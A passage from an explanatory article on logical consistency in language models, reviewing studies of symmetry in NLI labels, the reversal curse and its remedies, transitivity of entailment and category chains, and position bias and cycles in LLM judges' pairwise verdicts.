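A model contradicts itself if it accepts both "Anna is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Anna", but not if it rejects both, since the two people may be equally tall. Family words need particular care. "Brother of" is not symmetric, because a man's sibling may be his sister, and "son of" is not the exact inverse of "father of", because a father's child may be a daughter.

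Entailment between two sentences may hold in only one direction, as the earlier example of dogs and animals outdoors showed. Contradiction should hold in both directions, because two sentences contradict each other if no situation makes both true, whichever comes first.

### Contradictions that disappear after a swap

Li and colleagues tested whether NLI models follow this rule. They fine-tuned BERT on two collections of labelled sentence pairs, SNLI (built by Bowman and colleagues) and MultiNLI. The model labelled 90% of the SNLI test pairs correctly. They then formed 100,000 pairs from random photo captions on the same topic and had the model label each pair in both orders. They also tested an LSTM, an older type of network. The table shows how often a pair that a model called a contradiction in at least one order got a different label in the other (the conditional violation rate).

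| Model and training data | Trained on 5% of the labelled pairs | Trained on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 64.4% | 60.3% |
| BERT, MultiNLI | 69.3% | 58.9% |
| BERT, both | 62.4% | 59.6% |
| LSTM, both | 69.5% | 53.6% |

BERT trained on both collections improved by less than three points with twenty times as many labelled pairs. The LSTM was slightly more consistent than BERT when both models had all the data. Li and colleagues conclude that labelled examples do not explicitly teach consistency. This is plausible because a model can learn to label each pair well in the order given without ever comparing the two orders.

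In the published counts for one BERT model, 35% of the pairs it labeled contradictions in the first order became neutral after the swap, and 8% became entailments. The entailments are harder to defend, because a sentence can hardly entail one that contradicts it.

Whether a change from contradiction to neutral is an error depends on how the reader connects the two captions. If the reader always assumes that both describe one photo, as in SNLI's labeling, contradiction is symmetric. But the first caption also affects which photo the reader imagines. "A child is eating an ice cream" suggests a close-up, so "A crowd is watching a parade" may seem false of the same photo. In the other order, the reader imagines the parade first and can easily add a child with an ice cream to the crowd. Labeling the first order a contradiction is strictly wrong, since one photo could show both, but people might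 make the same mistake.

Random captions make this problem worse because they usually describe different photos. Many such pairs could reasonably count as contradictory if both captions must describe the same photo, and as neutral if they need not. In the training data, by contrast, people wrote each hypothesis for a particular premise. The 60% figure is therefore good evidence that BERT's labels are unstable on unfamiliar pairs, but weaker evidence about how it labels clear contradictions.

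Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, avoided the ambiguity by using an artificial language with exact rules. They trained four networks, all of types older than BERT, to sort sentence pairs into seven logical relations, then tested them on sentences with new nouns and verbs, such as "All blickets wug". Swapping the two sentences in a pair turns entailment into reverse entailment and vice versa, and leaves the other five relations unchanged. For each pair a network labelled correctly, the researchers checked whether it also labelled the swapped pair correctly.

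It did so in 87 to 100% of cases for six of the relations, but in only 57 to 67% for the seventh, in which exactly one of the two sentences is true. Nine times as much training data raised the latter figure to between 66 and 84%. The networks did better on entailment, where the label has to change, than on this form of contradiction, where it stays the same. Their results also varied greatly with the invented words used, although the choice of words had no bearing on the logic. One possible reason for the weak result is that the relations were not equally common in the training data.

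### Facts asked from both sides

In *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs*, Mruthyunjaya, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2023) tested the same rules on facts about people and things from T-REx. One test asks for a sibling of Lisa Simpson and for a sibling of Bart Simpson. The score is the number of fact pairs a model gets right in both directions, divided by the number it gets right in at least one.

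| Model | Symmetric relations | Inverse relations |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.9% | 18.1% |
| GPT-3 | 7.3% | 14.7% |
| GPT-4 | 38.2% | 15.3% |

These scores are low, but the scoring method counts some correct answers as wrong. It compares the model's top answer with one stored name, so a model that gives Maggie as Lisa's sibling may lose the point even though Maggie is her sister. The researchers also found inverse relations automatically, by looking for relations that often link the same two things in opposite directions. One of their examples pairs "instance of" with "has part", but these are not inverses, because a spaniel is an instance of a dog breed but not a part of one.

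Each model's score on inverse relations covers only the facts it gets right in at least one direction. BERT gets fewer right than GPT-4, so the two scores are based on different facts, and BERT's higher score doesn't show that it handles inverse relations better.

Another weakness of the test of asymmetric relations is that it mostly measures whether a model knows the facts. A model passes if it completes the original fact correctly and does not complete the reversed sentence with the original subject. A model that doesn't know the original fact therefore fails, even if it would never treat the relation as two-way. GPT-4 passed in 21.8% of cases.

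### The reversal curse

A model that answers only one of two such questions may have read about the fact in only one form. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, controlled for this by inventing people and descriptions of them, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They wrote each fact in 30 wordings, always putting the name first for 30 of the facts and the description first for another 30. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and then asked about the facts in both directions. The table gives the results for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters.

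| Order in training | Same order in the test | Reverse order in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model had learned many of the facts but could almost never recall them in the reverse direction. It also gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. Even a weak association with the correct name would probably have raised that probability, even if another answer had been more likely. The failure appeared in models of every size the researchers tested.

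"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar gap in facts about real people. GPT-4 was asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities and answered correctly 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when asked about her. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the test used only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, but the model still failed to reverse about two thirds of those facts.

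A model contradicts its earlier answer if it names the wrong son for Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not if it says it doesn't know. In both cases, it fails to draw an immediate conclusion from a fact it can recall.

The failure can disappear when the fact is in the prompt. A strong model that has just read "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" can usually name her son. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes using a fact in the prompt from retrieving one learned in training. The reversal curse concerns only retrieval. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't necessarily help, because the model must recall a fact before it can reason about it. To find Pfeiffer's son, it could recall each famous actor's mother in turn, but this is practical only if there are few candidates.

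### Training order or ignorance of inverses

A model might fail to reverse a relation because it doesn't know that "son of" reverses "parent of". Or it might know this but be unable to retrieve the first name in a sentence when given the second. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by varying the relation word and the order of the names independently.

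They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about invented people. Much of the text stated facts from both sides, for example "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", so the models could learn how the relation words correspond. For 500 test groups, the text gave only one side. After training on "A is the father of B", a model can face four questions:

| Question | Correct answer | Relation word | Order of the names |
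|---|---|---|---|
| "A is the father of whom?" | B | same | same |
| "Who is the son of A?" | B | inverse | same |
| "Who is the father of B?" | A | same | reversed |
| "B is the son of whom?" | A | inverse | reversed |

Under suitable training conditions, the models correctly answered more than 95% of questions like "Who is the son of A?", even though they had never read the answer in that form. They did far worse on both kinds of question with the names reversed, including "Who is the father of B?", which uses the same relation word as the training sentence. Symmetric relations such as "friend of", which have no inverse word to learn, showed the same gap.

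This is strong evidence that order matters, but it doesn't fully show that the models understood inverses. Zhu and colleagues chose the people in each fact independently, so most people probably had only one named relative. A model could then answer "Who is the son of A?" with the only person it associated with A, even if it ignored the word "son". This objection doesn't explain the effect of order, because B also had only one named relative, and the models still did poorly at retrieving that name.

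The researchers also put the fact in the prompt, as in "A is the father of B. B is the son of …", using people who were not in the training text. Accuracy rose from near zero to more than 95% once the models had trained on enough examples. With 10,000 training groups, accuracy on inverse relations was 13.5% when each group appeared in one version and 95% when it appeared in ten differently worded versions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also pass this test by a shortcut, because the prompt contains only two names and the model can answer with the one not used in the question.

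With still more training groups, the models got better at applying the reversal rule to facts in the prompt but worse at recalling facts from training. At 200,000 groups, they answered fewer than 5% of questions like "Who is the son of A?", probably because they had too many names to memorise. Larger models recalled more.

When the training text stated people's jobs in both orders, with sentences such as "A's job is chef" and "Chef is the job of A", the models answered questions in either direction about equally well. This may explain why chatbots can reverse many well-known facts, since such facts appear on the web in both orders. Zhu and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once, on text built from a few sentence patterns, and did not test the effect of order in models already trained on ordinary text.

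### Why hiding the first name helps

A left-to-right model trained on "Alice's child is Bob" learns to predict "Bob" after "Alice". It never has to predict "Alice" from "Bob", because "Bob" comes later. A masked diffusion model learns to restore hidden words, as BERT does, but it can also generate text by filling in a fully masked passage over several steps. During training, it sometimes has to restore "Alice" in "[MASK]'s child is Bob".

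Jeon and colleagues point out that this is only part of an explanation. In the training sentence the gap comes before "Bob", whereas in "Bob's parent is [MASK]" it comes after. They analysed a model with a single layer to find out why learning one should help with the other. The amount that "Bob" at position j adds to the score of "Alice" at a masked position i is

αᵢⱼ × Y(Alice, Bob)

Y(Alice, Bob) measures how strongly the word "Bob" supports the answer "Alice", regardless of where the two words appear. The attention weight αᵢⱼ, which depends on position, scales this support at the gap. If Y is 6 and the attention weight is 0.5 in the training sentence, "Bob" adds 3 points to the score of "Alice". With a weight of 0.3 in the reversed question, it adds 1.8, so training that raises Y increases the points added in both cases.

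In the corresponding left-to-right model, training on "Alice" followed by "Bob" raises Y(Bob, Alice) but never changes Y(Alice, Bob). Jeon and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version with two-word texts, the probability of the correct answer rises towards 1 in the trained order but stays at chance in the reverse order. This matches Zhu and colleagues' finding that order matters even when the relation word stays the same.

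The theory was tested on one-layer models trained on pairs of letters that always appeared in one order, separated or surrounded by filler symbols. The masked models got 34 to 56% of the reversed pairs right, depending on the length of the text, and a left-to-right model got none. The theory also predicts that reversal works best when the method for representing word positions affects only the attention weight, and worst when it also changes the information that a word supplies. The results matched this prediction. On texts of ten symbols, accuracy on reversed pairs was 11.5% with a method that mixes position into that information. It was 43.1% with RoPE, which is common in current models and affects only attention, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which adds a term for distance to the attention score.

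Jeon and colleagues then fine-tuned larger models on facts in one order. LLaDA and Dream are masked diffusion models, and the other three generate text from left to right. The table shows their accuracy when tested in the reverse order.

| Training facts | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, then child | 48.3% | 50.0% | 15.9% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
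| Child, then parent | 43.7% | 54.0% | 6.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Facts from T-REx | 81.5% | 35.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

Qwen 3.5 4B, a recent model designed for reasoning, learned at least 99% of these facts in the trained order but could reverse almost none of them. Some correct reverse answers may reflect earlier training, because the facts are about real people and things. That is unlikely to explain the whole advantage of LLaDA and Dream, since the other models' earlier training would also have covered them. Dream's weaker result on T-REx may have to do with its origin as a left-to-right model, but Jeon and colleagues did not test this.

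### One stored fact or two

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, argue that a model that answers in both directions stores two facts, rather than a single fact it can read from either side. They compared ordinary left-to-right training with two methods that hide words. One was the masked training used for BERT. The other kept a left-to-right model but showed it each sentence twice, first with some words hidden and then in full.

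For part of each dataset, the training data included facts in both directions, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible. It included the test facts in only one direction, and models with ordinary training reversed almost none of these. Like Zhu and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that learning how a relation reverses is not enough for a model to reverse a new fact. The methods that hide words did better, but only if they sometimes hid the first name.

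| Dataset | Masked training | Left-to-right training with hidden words | Either method, first name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Except on the artificial symbols, the two methods used different models, BERT-large and Gemma 3 4B, so the training method may not explain the gap between them. The last column is more informative. To retrieve a name in the reverse direction, the model must be trained to predict that name from the rest of the sentence.

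Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the activations just before the answer. If a fact and its reverse shared one representation, their activations should be more alike than those of unrelated facts, but the researchers did not find this. They then trained a simple classifier on the differences between activations. For the left-to-right model, it could not distinguish pairs made of a fact and its reverse from pairs made of a fact and an unrelated one. For BERT, it mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same subject. The researchers conclude that the models store each direction separately.

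The activations are weaker evidence for this than the accuracy results. They come from just before the model answers "Bob" in one direction and "Alice" in the other, so they could differ even if an earlier step used the same stored fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues also note that their classifier can detect only linear patterns, so the two directions could still be linked in a more complex way.

Jeon and colleagues' idea of shared storage is compatible with the idea of two entries. In their model, "[MASK]'s child is Bob" and "Bob's parent is [MASK]" share the entry Y(Alice, Bob), because both require predicting "Alice" from "Bob". Predicting "Bob" from "Alice" uses a separate entry, Y(Bob, Alice). Masked training can fill in both entries because it sometimes hides one name and sometimes the other. This also explains why accuracy falls to zero when training never hides the name that comes first.

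On the artificial symbols, hiding only the first name was enough for the left-to-right model, but masked training succeeded consistently only when it hid both names at different times. This does not fully fit Jeon and colleagues' theory, under which hiding the first name should already help. However, their one-layer experiments contain no relation words, so a model does not have to learn which word reverses which. The extra training may help with learning this.

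### The identity bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, looked for a remedy that keeps left-to-right training and adds no reversed facts. Their identity bridge consists of extra sentences that link a person to their own name. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples, using three kinds of question and answer:

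- "The name of Alice's husband is? Bob." (repeated six times)
- "The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice."
- "The name of Bob is? Bob."

Accuracy on the test question "The wife of Bob is?" reached about 50%, compared with almost zero after training on the husbands alone. Ma and colleagues explain this as a transfer between two descriptions of the same person. The model learns that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" share a name, and that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice. It can then apply the second fact to Bob, much as it might infer that Mike speaks Japanese after learning that he lives in Japan and that other residents speak it.

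They also show mathematically why such sentences can help in a one-layer model. The weights that link the names can be written as a small table, in which x is the strength of the missing link from Bob to Alice:

| Name in the question | Support for "Alice" | Support for "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | x | 1 |

Training fixes the three other entries but not x. Under the theory's assumptions, gradient descent, the usual training procedure, favours tables with a small nuclear norm, a measure of complexity that is lower when rows are similar. In this simplified table, the norm is √5 (about 2.24) when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, so the simplest table includes the reverse link. Without the identity sentences, the Alice–Alice and Bob–Bob entries would be 0 and the norm would be 1 + x, which is smallest when x is 0, so the reverse link would stay empty.

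The theory also assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". It therefore explains how a model that already represents two relations as inverses could retrieve a fact in reverse, but not how the model would learn that they are inverses.

In practice the remedy is fragile. It failed completely when Ma and colleagues replaced the sentence about the wife of Alice's husband with the plain sentence "The name of Alice is? Alice". The model then answered about 60% of questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob", copying the name in the question. Accuracy also fell with name length, from close to 100% for names of one token to about 10% for names of three. It ranged from 12% to 55% across the values they tried for weight decay, a training setting that keeps the weights small.

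Ma and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the view that a left-to-right model must train on the reverse direction. Bob's name never comes before Alice's in their training sentences, but "The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice" still trains the model to produce Alice's name in answer to a question about Bob, described as "Alice's husband". The remedy therefore fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that a model must practise predicting the name it will later need to retrieve.

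The 2026 experiments all used models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show how often the largest current models fail in this way.

### When a model should not reverse a fact

Swapping A and B in "A is B" often produces a false statement. For example, every spaniel is a dog, but not every dog is a spaniel. As Jeon and colleagues explain, a valid test has to replace the relation with its inverse as well as swap the names. Coda-Forno and colleagues used nonsense sentences such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", which correctly reverses to "glon are less dangerous than femp". A model that learned the first sentence and then completed "Glon are more dangerous than …" with "femp" would contradict what it had learned.

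A remedy that makes reversal easier could also make models wrongly accept swapped statements more often. In Jeon and colleagues' experiment with pairs of letters, the model with ALiBi restored almost every pair in the untrained order, although no relation word indicated whether the pair could be reversed. They caution that the result doesn't make ALiBi the better choice for tasks where order matters. A full test of a remedy would therefore also include asymmetric relations, and count how often the model wrongly accepts a swapped statement as well as how often it retrieves a valid inverse.

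## Transitivity of entailment and category membership

A symmetry test compares a model's answers for the same two sentences in both orders. A transitivity test uses three sentences, and the model's answers for two of the pairs limit which answers are consistent for the third pair.

### Four rules for three sentences

Li and colleagues state four rules for NLI. P, H and Z are three sentences about the same situation.

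| Label for P and H | Label for H and Z | Label for P and Z |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | entailment | must be entailment |
| entailment | contradiction | must be contradiction |
| neutral | entailment | cannot be contradiction |
| neutral | contradiction | cannot be entailment |

The earlier example about John's trip illustrates the second rule, and small changes to it illustrate the others:

- **Entailment, entailment:** "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", which entails "John is traveling". The first sentence must therefore entail the last.
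- **Entailment, contradiction:** Being on the train entails traveling to Berlin, which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", so being on the train must contradict it too.
- **Neutral, entailment:** "John is traveling to Berlin" is neutral towards "John is on a train to Berlin", since he may be driving. Being on a train to Berlin entails being on a train. Traveling to Berlin therefore cannot contradict being on a train, because it would then also rule out a train to Berlin.
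- **Neutral, contradiction:** Being on a train to Berlin contradicts having lunch there. Traveling to Berlin therefore cannot entail having lunch there, because it would then rule out the train.

A very literal reader could consistently call both pairs with the lunch sentence neutral, since John might be eating in the dining car as the train enters Berlin. A model breaks the second rule only if it says that traveling to Berlin contradicts having lunch there but being on the train does not.

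### Why the violation rate depends on the rule

Li and colleagues tested the rules on 100,000 triples of random photo captions, chosen in the same way as the pairs in their symmetry test. BERT, fine-tuned on all the labelled pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, broke a rule in 14.8% of the triples that met a rule's condition. The rate was the same after training on 5% of those pairs. The LSTM's rate fell from 21.0% with 5% of the pairs to 16.0% with all of them.

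The paper's introduction gives a much higher figure for the second rule. When BERT found an entailment followed by a contradiction, it failed to label the third pair a contradiction in about 46% of cases. A later breakdown gives the 49.6% mentioned earlier, and 46.5% for a model with extra training on the rules, so the introduction may refer to a different model.

The table shows how the violation rate can be near 50% for one rule but 15% overall. The second column follows from the published violation rates. The last column shows how often BERT would have broken each rule if its third label had been unrelated to the first two, given that it labelled 21% of third pairs entailment, 19% contradiction and 60% neutral.

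| Rule | Triples that meet the condition | Rule broken | Rule broken if the third label were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, entailment → entailment | 4% | 16.0% | 79% |
| Entailment, contradiction → contradiction | 4% | 49.6% | 81% |
| Neutral, entailment → not contradiction | 13% | 9.0% | 19% |
| Neutral, contradiction → not entailment | 11% | 9.3% | 21% |

Three quarters of the triples that meet a rule's condition fall under the two rules that begin with neutral. These rules are easy to satisfy because each excludes only one label, which BERT gave to only about a fifth of pairs. The overall rate therefore mostly reflects these two rules.

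Even so, BERT broke the first rule about a fifth as often as unrelated labels would have, but the second more than half as often. Part of the reason may be that BERT's contradiction labels were unstable anyway. Swapping two captions changed 43% of these labels, so a 50% rate when one caption replaces another does not show a special difficulty with chains. As in the symmetry test, a model may also take the captions to describe one photo in some pairs and different photos in others.

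### Failing to draw a conclusion and denying it

These counts combine two kinds of error. If a model labels P as entailing H and H as entailing Z, it follows that P entails Z. The model fails to draw this conclusion if it labels P and Z neutral, and contradicts it if it labels them a contradiction.

Both errors break the first rule, because "neutral" means that P leaves open whether Z is true, which is impossible if the other two labels are correct. A chat model that answers "I don't know" makes no such claim, so it does not contradict itself. Only a definite claim of entailment or contradiction can break the rules that begin with neutral, so a model that is too cautious never breaks them.

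### Chains of cause and effect

*WIQA* (Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar rule for causes. People drew graphs of what influences what in 379 short texts about processes such as beach erosion. In one graph, stronger wind leads to bigger waves, and bigger waves lead to more erosion. The graphs yielded 40,695 questions of the form "Does X result in Y?", with the possible answers "correct", "opposite" and "no effect". The answer for a chain depends on how many of its links are negative, because one negative link reverses the effect and two cancel out.

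BERT, fine-tuned on these questions, answered 73.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 96.3% for people. Accuracy fell as the chains got longer. For example, predicting that a cloudy day means less sunshine is easier than predicting that it means less photosynthesis. Tandon and colleagues also checked whether models that accepted each link of a chain accepted the indirect effect, and found them far less consistent than people.

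Causal links do not always form a valid chain, however. More rain helps plants grow, and plants reduce erosion, but rain also washes soil away. Someone can accept both links and still consistently say that more rain causes more erosion. For the test set, Tandon and colleagues had five people answer each question and kept only the questions on which at least three agreed, which should have removed some unclear cases.

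### Testing the rules with antonyms

Random captions seldom meet the conditions of the first two rules. Wu and Last (2025), in *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, generate more suitable triples by replacing one word with its antonym:

1. They take a premise and a hypothesis from an existing NLI dataset and choose a noun, verb, adjective or adverb in the hypothesis.
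2. They look up its antonyms in WordNet and insert the one that best fits the rest of the sentence.
3. A grammar checker and a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences remove faulty results.
4. The NLI model under test labels the original and the modified hypothesis in both orders. Wu and Last keep the pair only if both labels are "entailment" or both are "contradiction".
5. The model also labels the premise with each hypothesis, and Wu and Last check whether its labels obey the rule that applies.

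Most replacements produce a contradiction, which tests the second and fourth rules. Some leave the model with an entailment in both directions, which tests the first and third. The test needs no human labels because it compares the model's predictions only with each other. *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (2022) had already applied this principle to a model that predicts whether two words are synonyms or one is a broader term for the other. That model broke transitivity in every language tested.

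Wu and Last generated 18,398 modified sentences and tested four NLI models: BART, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. The table shows the lowest and highest rates among the four models, counting only cases that meet a rule's condition. WANLI is a dataset of sentence pairs that a language model wrote and people revised.

| Rule | MultiNLI | SNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
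| Entailment, entailment → entailment | 6–10% | 5–19% | 7–12% |
| Entailment, contradiction → contradiction | 26–35% | 15–29% | 12–17% |
| Neutral, entailment → not contradiction | 2–5% | 1–6% | 7–12% |
| Neutral, contradiction → not entailment | 1–2% | 1–3% | 2–3% |

The models again broke the second rule most often on every dataset in the table. The rates are lower than Li and colleagues' 49.6%, partly because the fourth step removes contradictions that disappear when the sentences are swapped. Accuracy did not predict consistency well. The models labelled 88 to 91% of the MultiNLI pairs correctly and only 62 to 67% of the WANLI pairs, yet all four broke the second rule about half as often on WANLI as on MultiNLI. Rates on a fourth dataset, ANLI, ranged from 0% to 52%, but it had only 801 sentences across three subsets, so many of these rates are based on only a few cases.

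Some violations are clear model errors. In one example, the premise says that regulation is not ruled out in the future. A model predicted that this premise entails both "Regulation is a possibility for the future" and "Regulation is a possibility for the past", even though it also predicted that the first statement contradicts the second. Nothing in the premise supports the statement about the past.

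In other cases the labels are inconsistent, but the error is in an earlier label, not the third. One premise describes two economists who studied millions of accident claims. The model labeled it as entailing that "two qualified researchers" looked into such claims, and labeled that second sentence as contradicting the same sentence with "unqualified". It then labeled the premise and the "unqualified" version neutral. This third label may be the most reasonable, since the premise doesn't mention qualifications. The mistake was probably in the first label, rather than in how the model combined the first two.

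Misunderstanding words can have the same effect. A model treated "not very fat" as entailing "not very thin", although someone who is not very fat may be very thin. Wu and Last checked 100 pairs that models had labelled as entailing each other and judged 20% of those labels wrong. Such errors could explain many violations of the first and third rules.

A violation reflects a flaw in the test if the modified sentence has no clear meaning, because then no label is correct. For example, WordNet lists "differ" as an antonym of "are", and some of the resulting nonsensical sentences passed the filter. In a sample that Wu and Last checked by hand, 18% of the sentences the filter accepted were unacceptable.

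The test also misses some inconsistencies. If two hypotheses entail each other, they are equivalent, so a premise that is neutral towards one must be neutral towards the other. Wu and Last count a change from neutral to contradiction as a violation but not a change from neutral to entailment.

### Chains of categories

Category membership is simpler because every link is of the same kind, as in the earlier example of spaniels, dogs and animals. *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models* (2023) took chains where a model had named both direct links and checked whether it also named the indirect one.

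| Model | Indirect link also named | Chains tested |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79% | 169 |
| T5 | 47% | 141 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88% | 493 |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 562 |

Each model's score covers only the chains whose links it had named, so GPT-4's lower score does not show that it was less consistent than GPT-3.5. A model that calls a golden retriever a dog, a pet and a breed, but doesn't mention "mammal", also has not denied that the dog is one. Richardson and colleagues' cloze test has a related weakness. The narrower and the broader word, such as "flea" and "insect", compete for one blank, and larger models can score worse because they favour the narrower one.

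In *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, Lin and Ng (2022) trained a classifier to recognise from BERT's activations whether one word names a kind of another. When the classifier recognised that A is a kind of B and B is a kind of C, it also recognised that A is a kind of C in about 80% of cases. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) object that the classifier's training included pairs like A and C, so it could have learned them without relying on transitivity.

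Cao and colleagues trained hidden-state probes on direct links only, then tested them on chains of two to nine links with different words. They subtracted the score of a probe trained on random numbers. The remaining score for recognising the broader category was 0.15 for LLaMA 3.1 8B, 0.11 for ModernBERT and slightly below zero for LLaDA (a perfect raw score would be 1). Scores fell as the chains got longer.

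This is weak evidence of a failure of transitivity in particular, because the probes were also poor at recognising direct links between new words, where LLaMA scored only 0.25. If a probe barely detects that a robin is a bird, it is unlikely to show whether the model connects robins with animals. The probes also measure only what a simple classifier can read from the activations, and a model might still answer correctly when asked.

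### Exceptions in everyday categories

People do not treat everyday categories as strictly transitive either. *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories* (Hampton, 1982) found in two experiments that people consistently accepted some category statements even though they knew of counterexamples. For example, someone might agree that a car seat is a kind of chair and that chairs are furniture, but not that a car seat is furniture.

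This is a contradiction only if "chairs are furniture" means that every chair is furniture. In everyday use, it may mean only that typical chairs are furniture, and a car seat is not a typical chair. A model that gives the same three answers may have learned ordinary usage, in which case counting them as a violation is a flaw in the test. But if the model accepts "every car seat is a chair" and "every chair is furniture", it cannot consistently deny that every car seat is furniture.

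Borderline cases are a further problem. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students judged 540 item-category pairs in two sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and gave the same answers both times. They disagreed about items such as bookends, and often changed their answers between sessions. A test based on such items would find inconsistency in people too, so clear cases such as biological species are a better choice.

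Some relations only look transitive, which is why Cao and colleagues exclude "part of" from their transitivity test. A finger is part of a violinist and a violinist is part of an orchestra, but few people would call the finger part of the orchestra.

### Tests on recent models

The 2025 and 2026 tests described here provide little evidence about the strongest chatbots. Wu and Last used o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to suggest antonyms, but left consistency tests of systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini to later work. Richardson and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* includes GPT-5.4, but its four main reformulations are double negation, a reversed negation, the passive voice and the contrapositive, which turns "if A, then B" into "if not B, then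 not A". None of them connects three statements, so a model could pass all four and still reject the conclusion of a chain after accepting every step.

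## Order effects and cycles in pairwise judgements

Many requests, such as a request for a summary, have no single correct answer. To find out which of two systems handles them better, developers often give both answers to another language model, the judge, and ask which is better. Three of the consistency rules apply to its verdicts:

- **Order:** The same text should win whichever one comes first in the prompt. (In the symmetry test for NLI, the label stays the same after a swap. Here the judge has to change its answer from "A" to "B", because the texts have changed places.)
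- **Negation:** If the judge calls one text better, it should name the other when asked which is worse.
- **Transitivity:** A judge that prefers P to Q and Q to R should prefer P to R. If it prefers R to P, its verdicts form a cycle.

A judge has a position bias if it favours a text because of its place in the prompt.

### Scoring a table of verdicts

*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines a score for each rule. Suppose a judge compares every pair of four summaries, P, Q, R and S, in both orders. Each cell in the table gives the winner of one comparison.

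| First text | P second | Q second | R second | S second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | P | R | P |
| Q | Q | – | Q | Q |
| R | R | Q | – | R |
| S | P | Q | R | – |

The order score is the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders. Only the pair P and Q fails, because the judge picks whichever comes first, so the score is 5/6, or 83%. For the negation score, the tester repeats all 12 prompts with "worse" instead of "better". If the judge picks the other text in 9 of them, the score is 75%.

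The transitivity score depends on a chosen number of texts, K:

s(K) = subsets of K texts without a cycle / subsets of K texts examined

Liu and colleagues examine at most 1,000 random subsets. Their published algorithm uses one order per pair, here the cells above the diagonal. In those cells, P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, so one of the four subsets of three contains a cycle and s(3) is 75%. The only subset of four contains the same cycle, so s(4) is 0%. With the cells below the diagonal, both scores would be 100%, because Q beats P there and the cycle disappears.

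Scores for different values of K are not comparable. K texts have K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(K(K−1)/2) possible sets of verdicts, of which K! form a ranking. A judge that flipped a coin would score 75% (6/8) with three texts but only 12% (120/1,024) with five.

Position bias can also raise the transitivity score. A judge that always picks the first text scores 0% on order and negation but 100% on transitivity. This happens because the algorithm always puts the same text of a pair first, so the verdicts rank the texts by their place in the list.

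### Ten models as judges

Liu and colleagues tested ten models on three tasks: judging which summary is more coherent, which document is more relevant to a question, and which event in a short story comes later. The table shows the results for summaries. The judges answered immediately in every column except the last, where they reasoned step by step.

| Judge | Agrees with people | Order | Negation | Transitivity, s(5) | s(5) with reasoning |
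|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 57.5% | 57.5% | 66.2% | 88.3% | 42.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6% | 59.9% | 51.2% | 95.1% | 64.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.3% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 82.5% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.8% | 76.1% | 48.9% | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 72.7% | 72.8% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.8% | 78.1% | 78.2% | 94.8% | 74.0% |

Even the most consistent of these judges, Gemma-2-9B, changed its verdict on more than a fifth of the pairs after a swap. Llama-3-8B named the same summary as both better and worse about half the time. The models were generally more consistent when judging the order of events, which is more objective. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored above 91% on all three rules on that task.

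The high transitivity scores do not necessarily reflect good judgement. Llama-2-7B agreed with people only slightly more often than chance, yet its judgements contained no cycle in 88% of subsets. A consistent position bias could produce this result.

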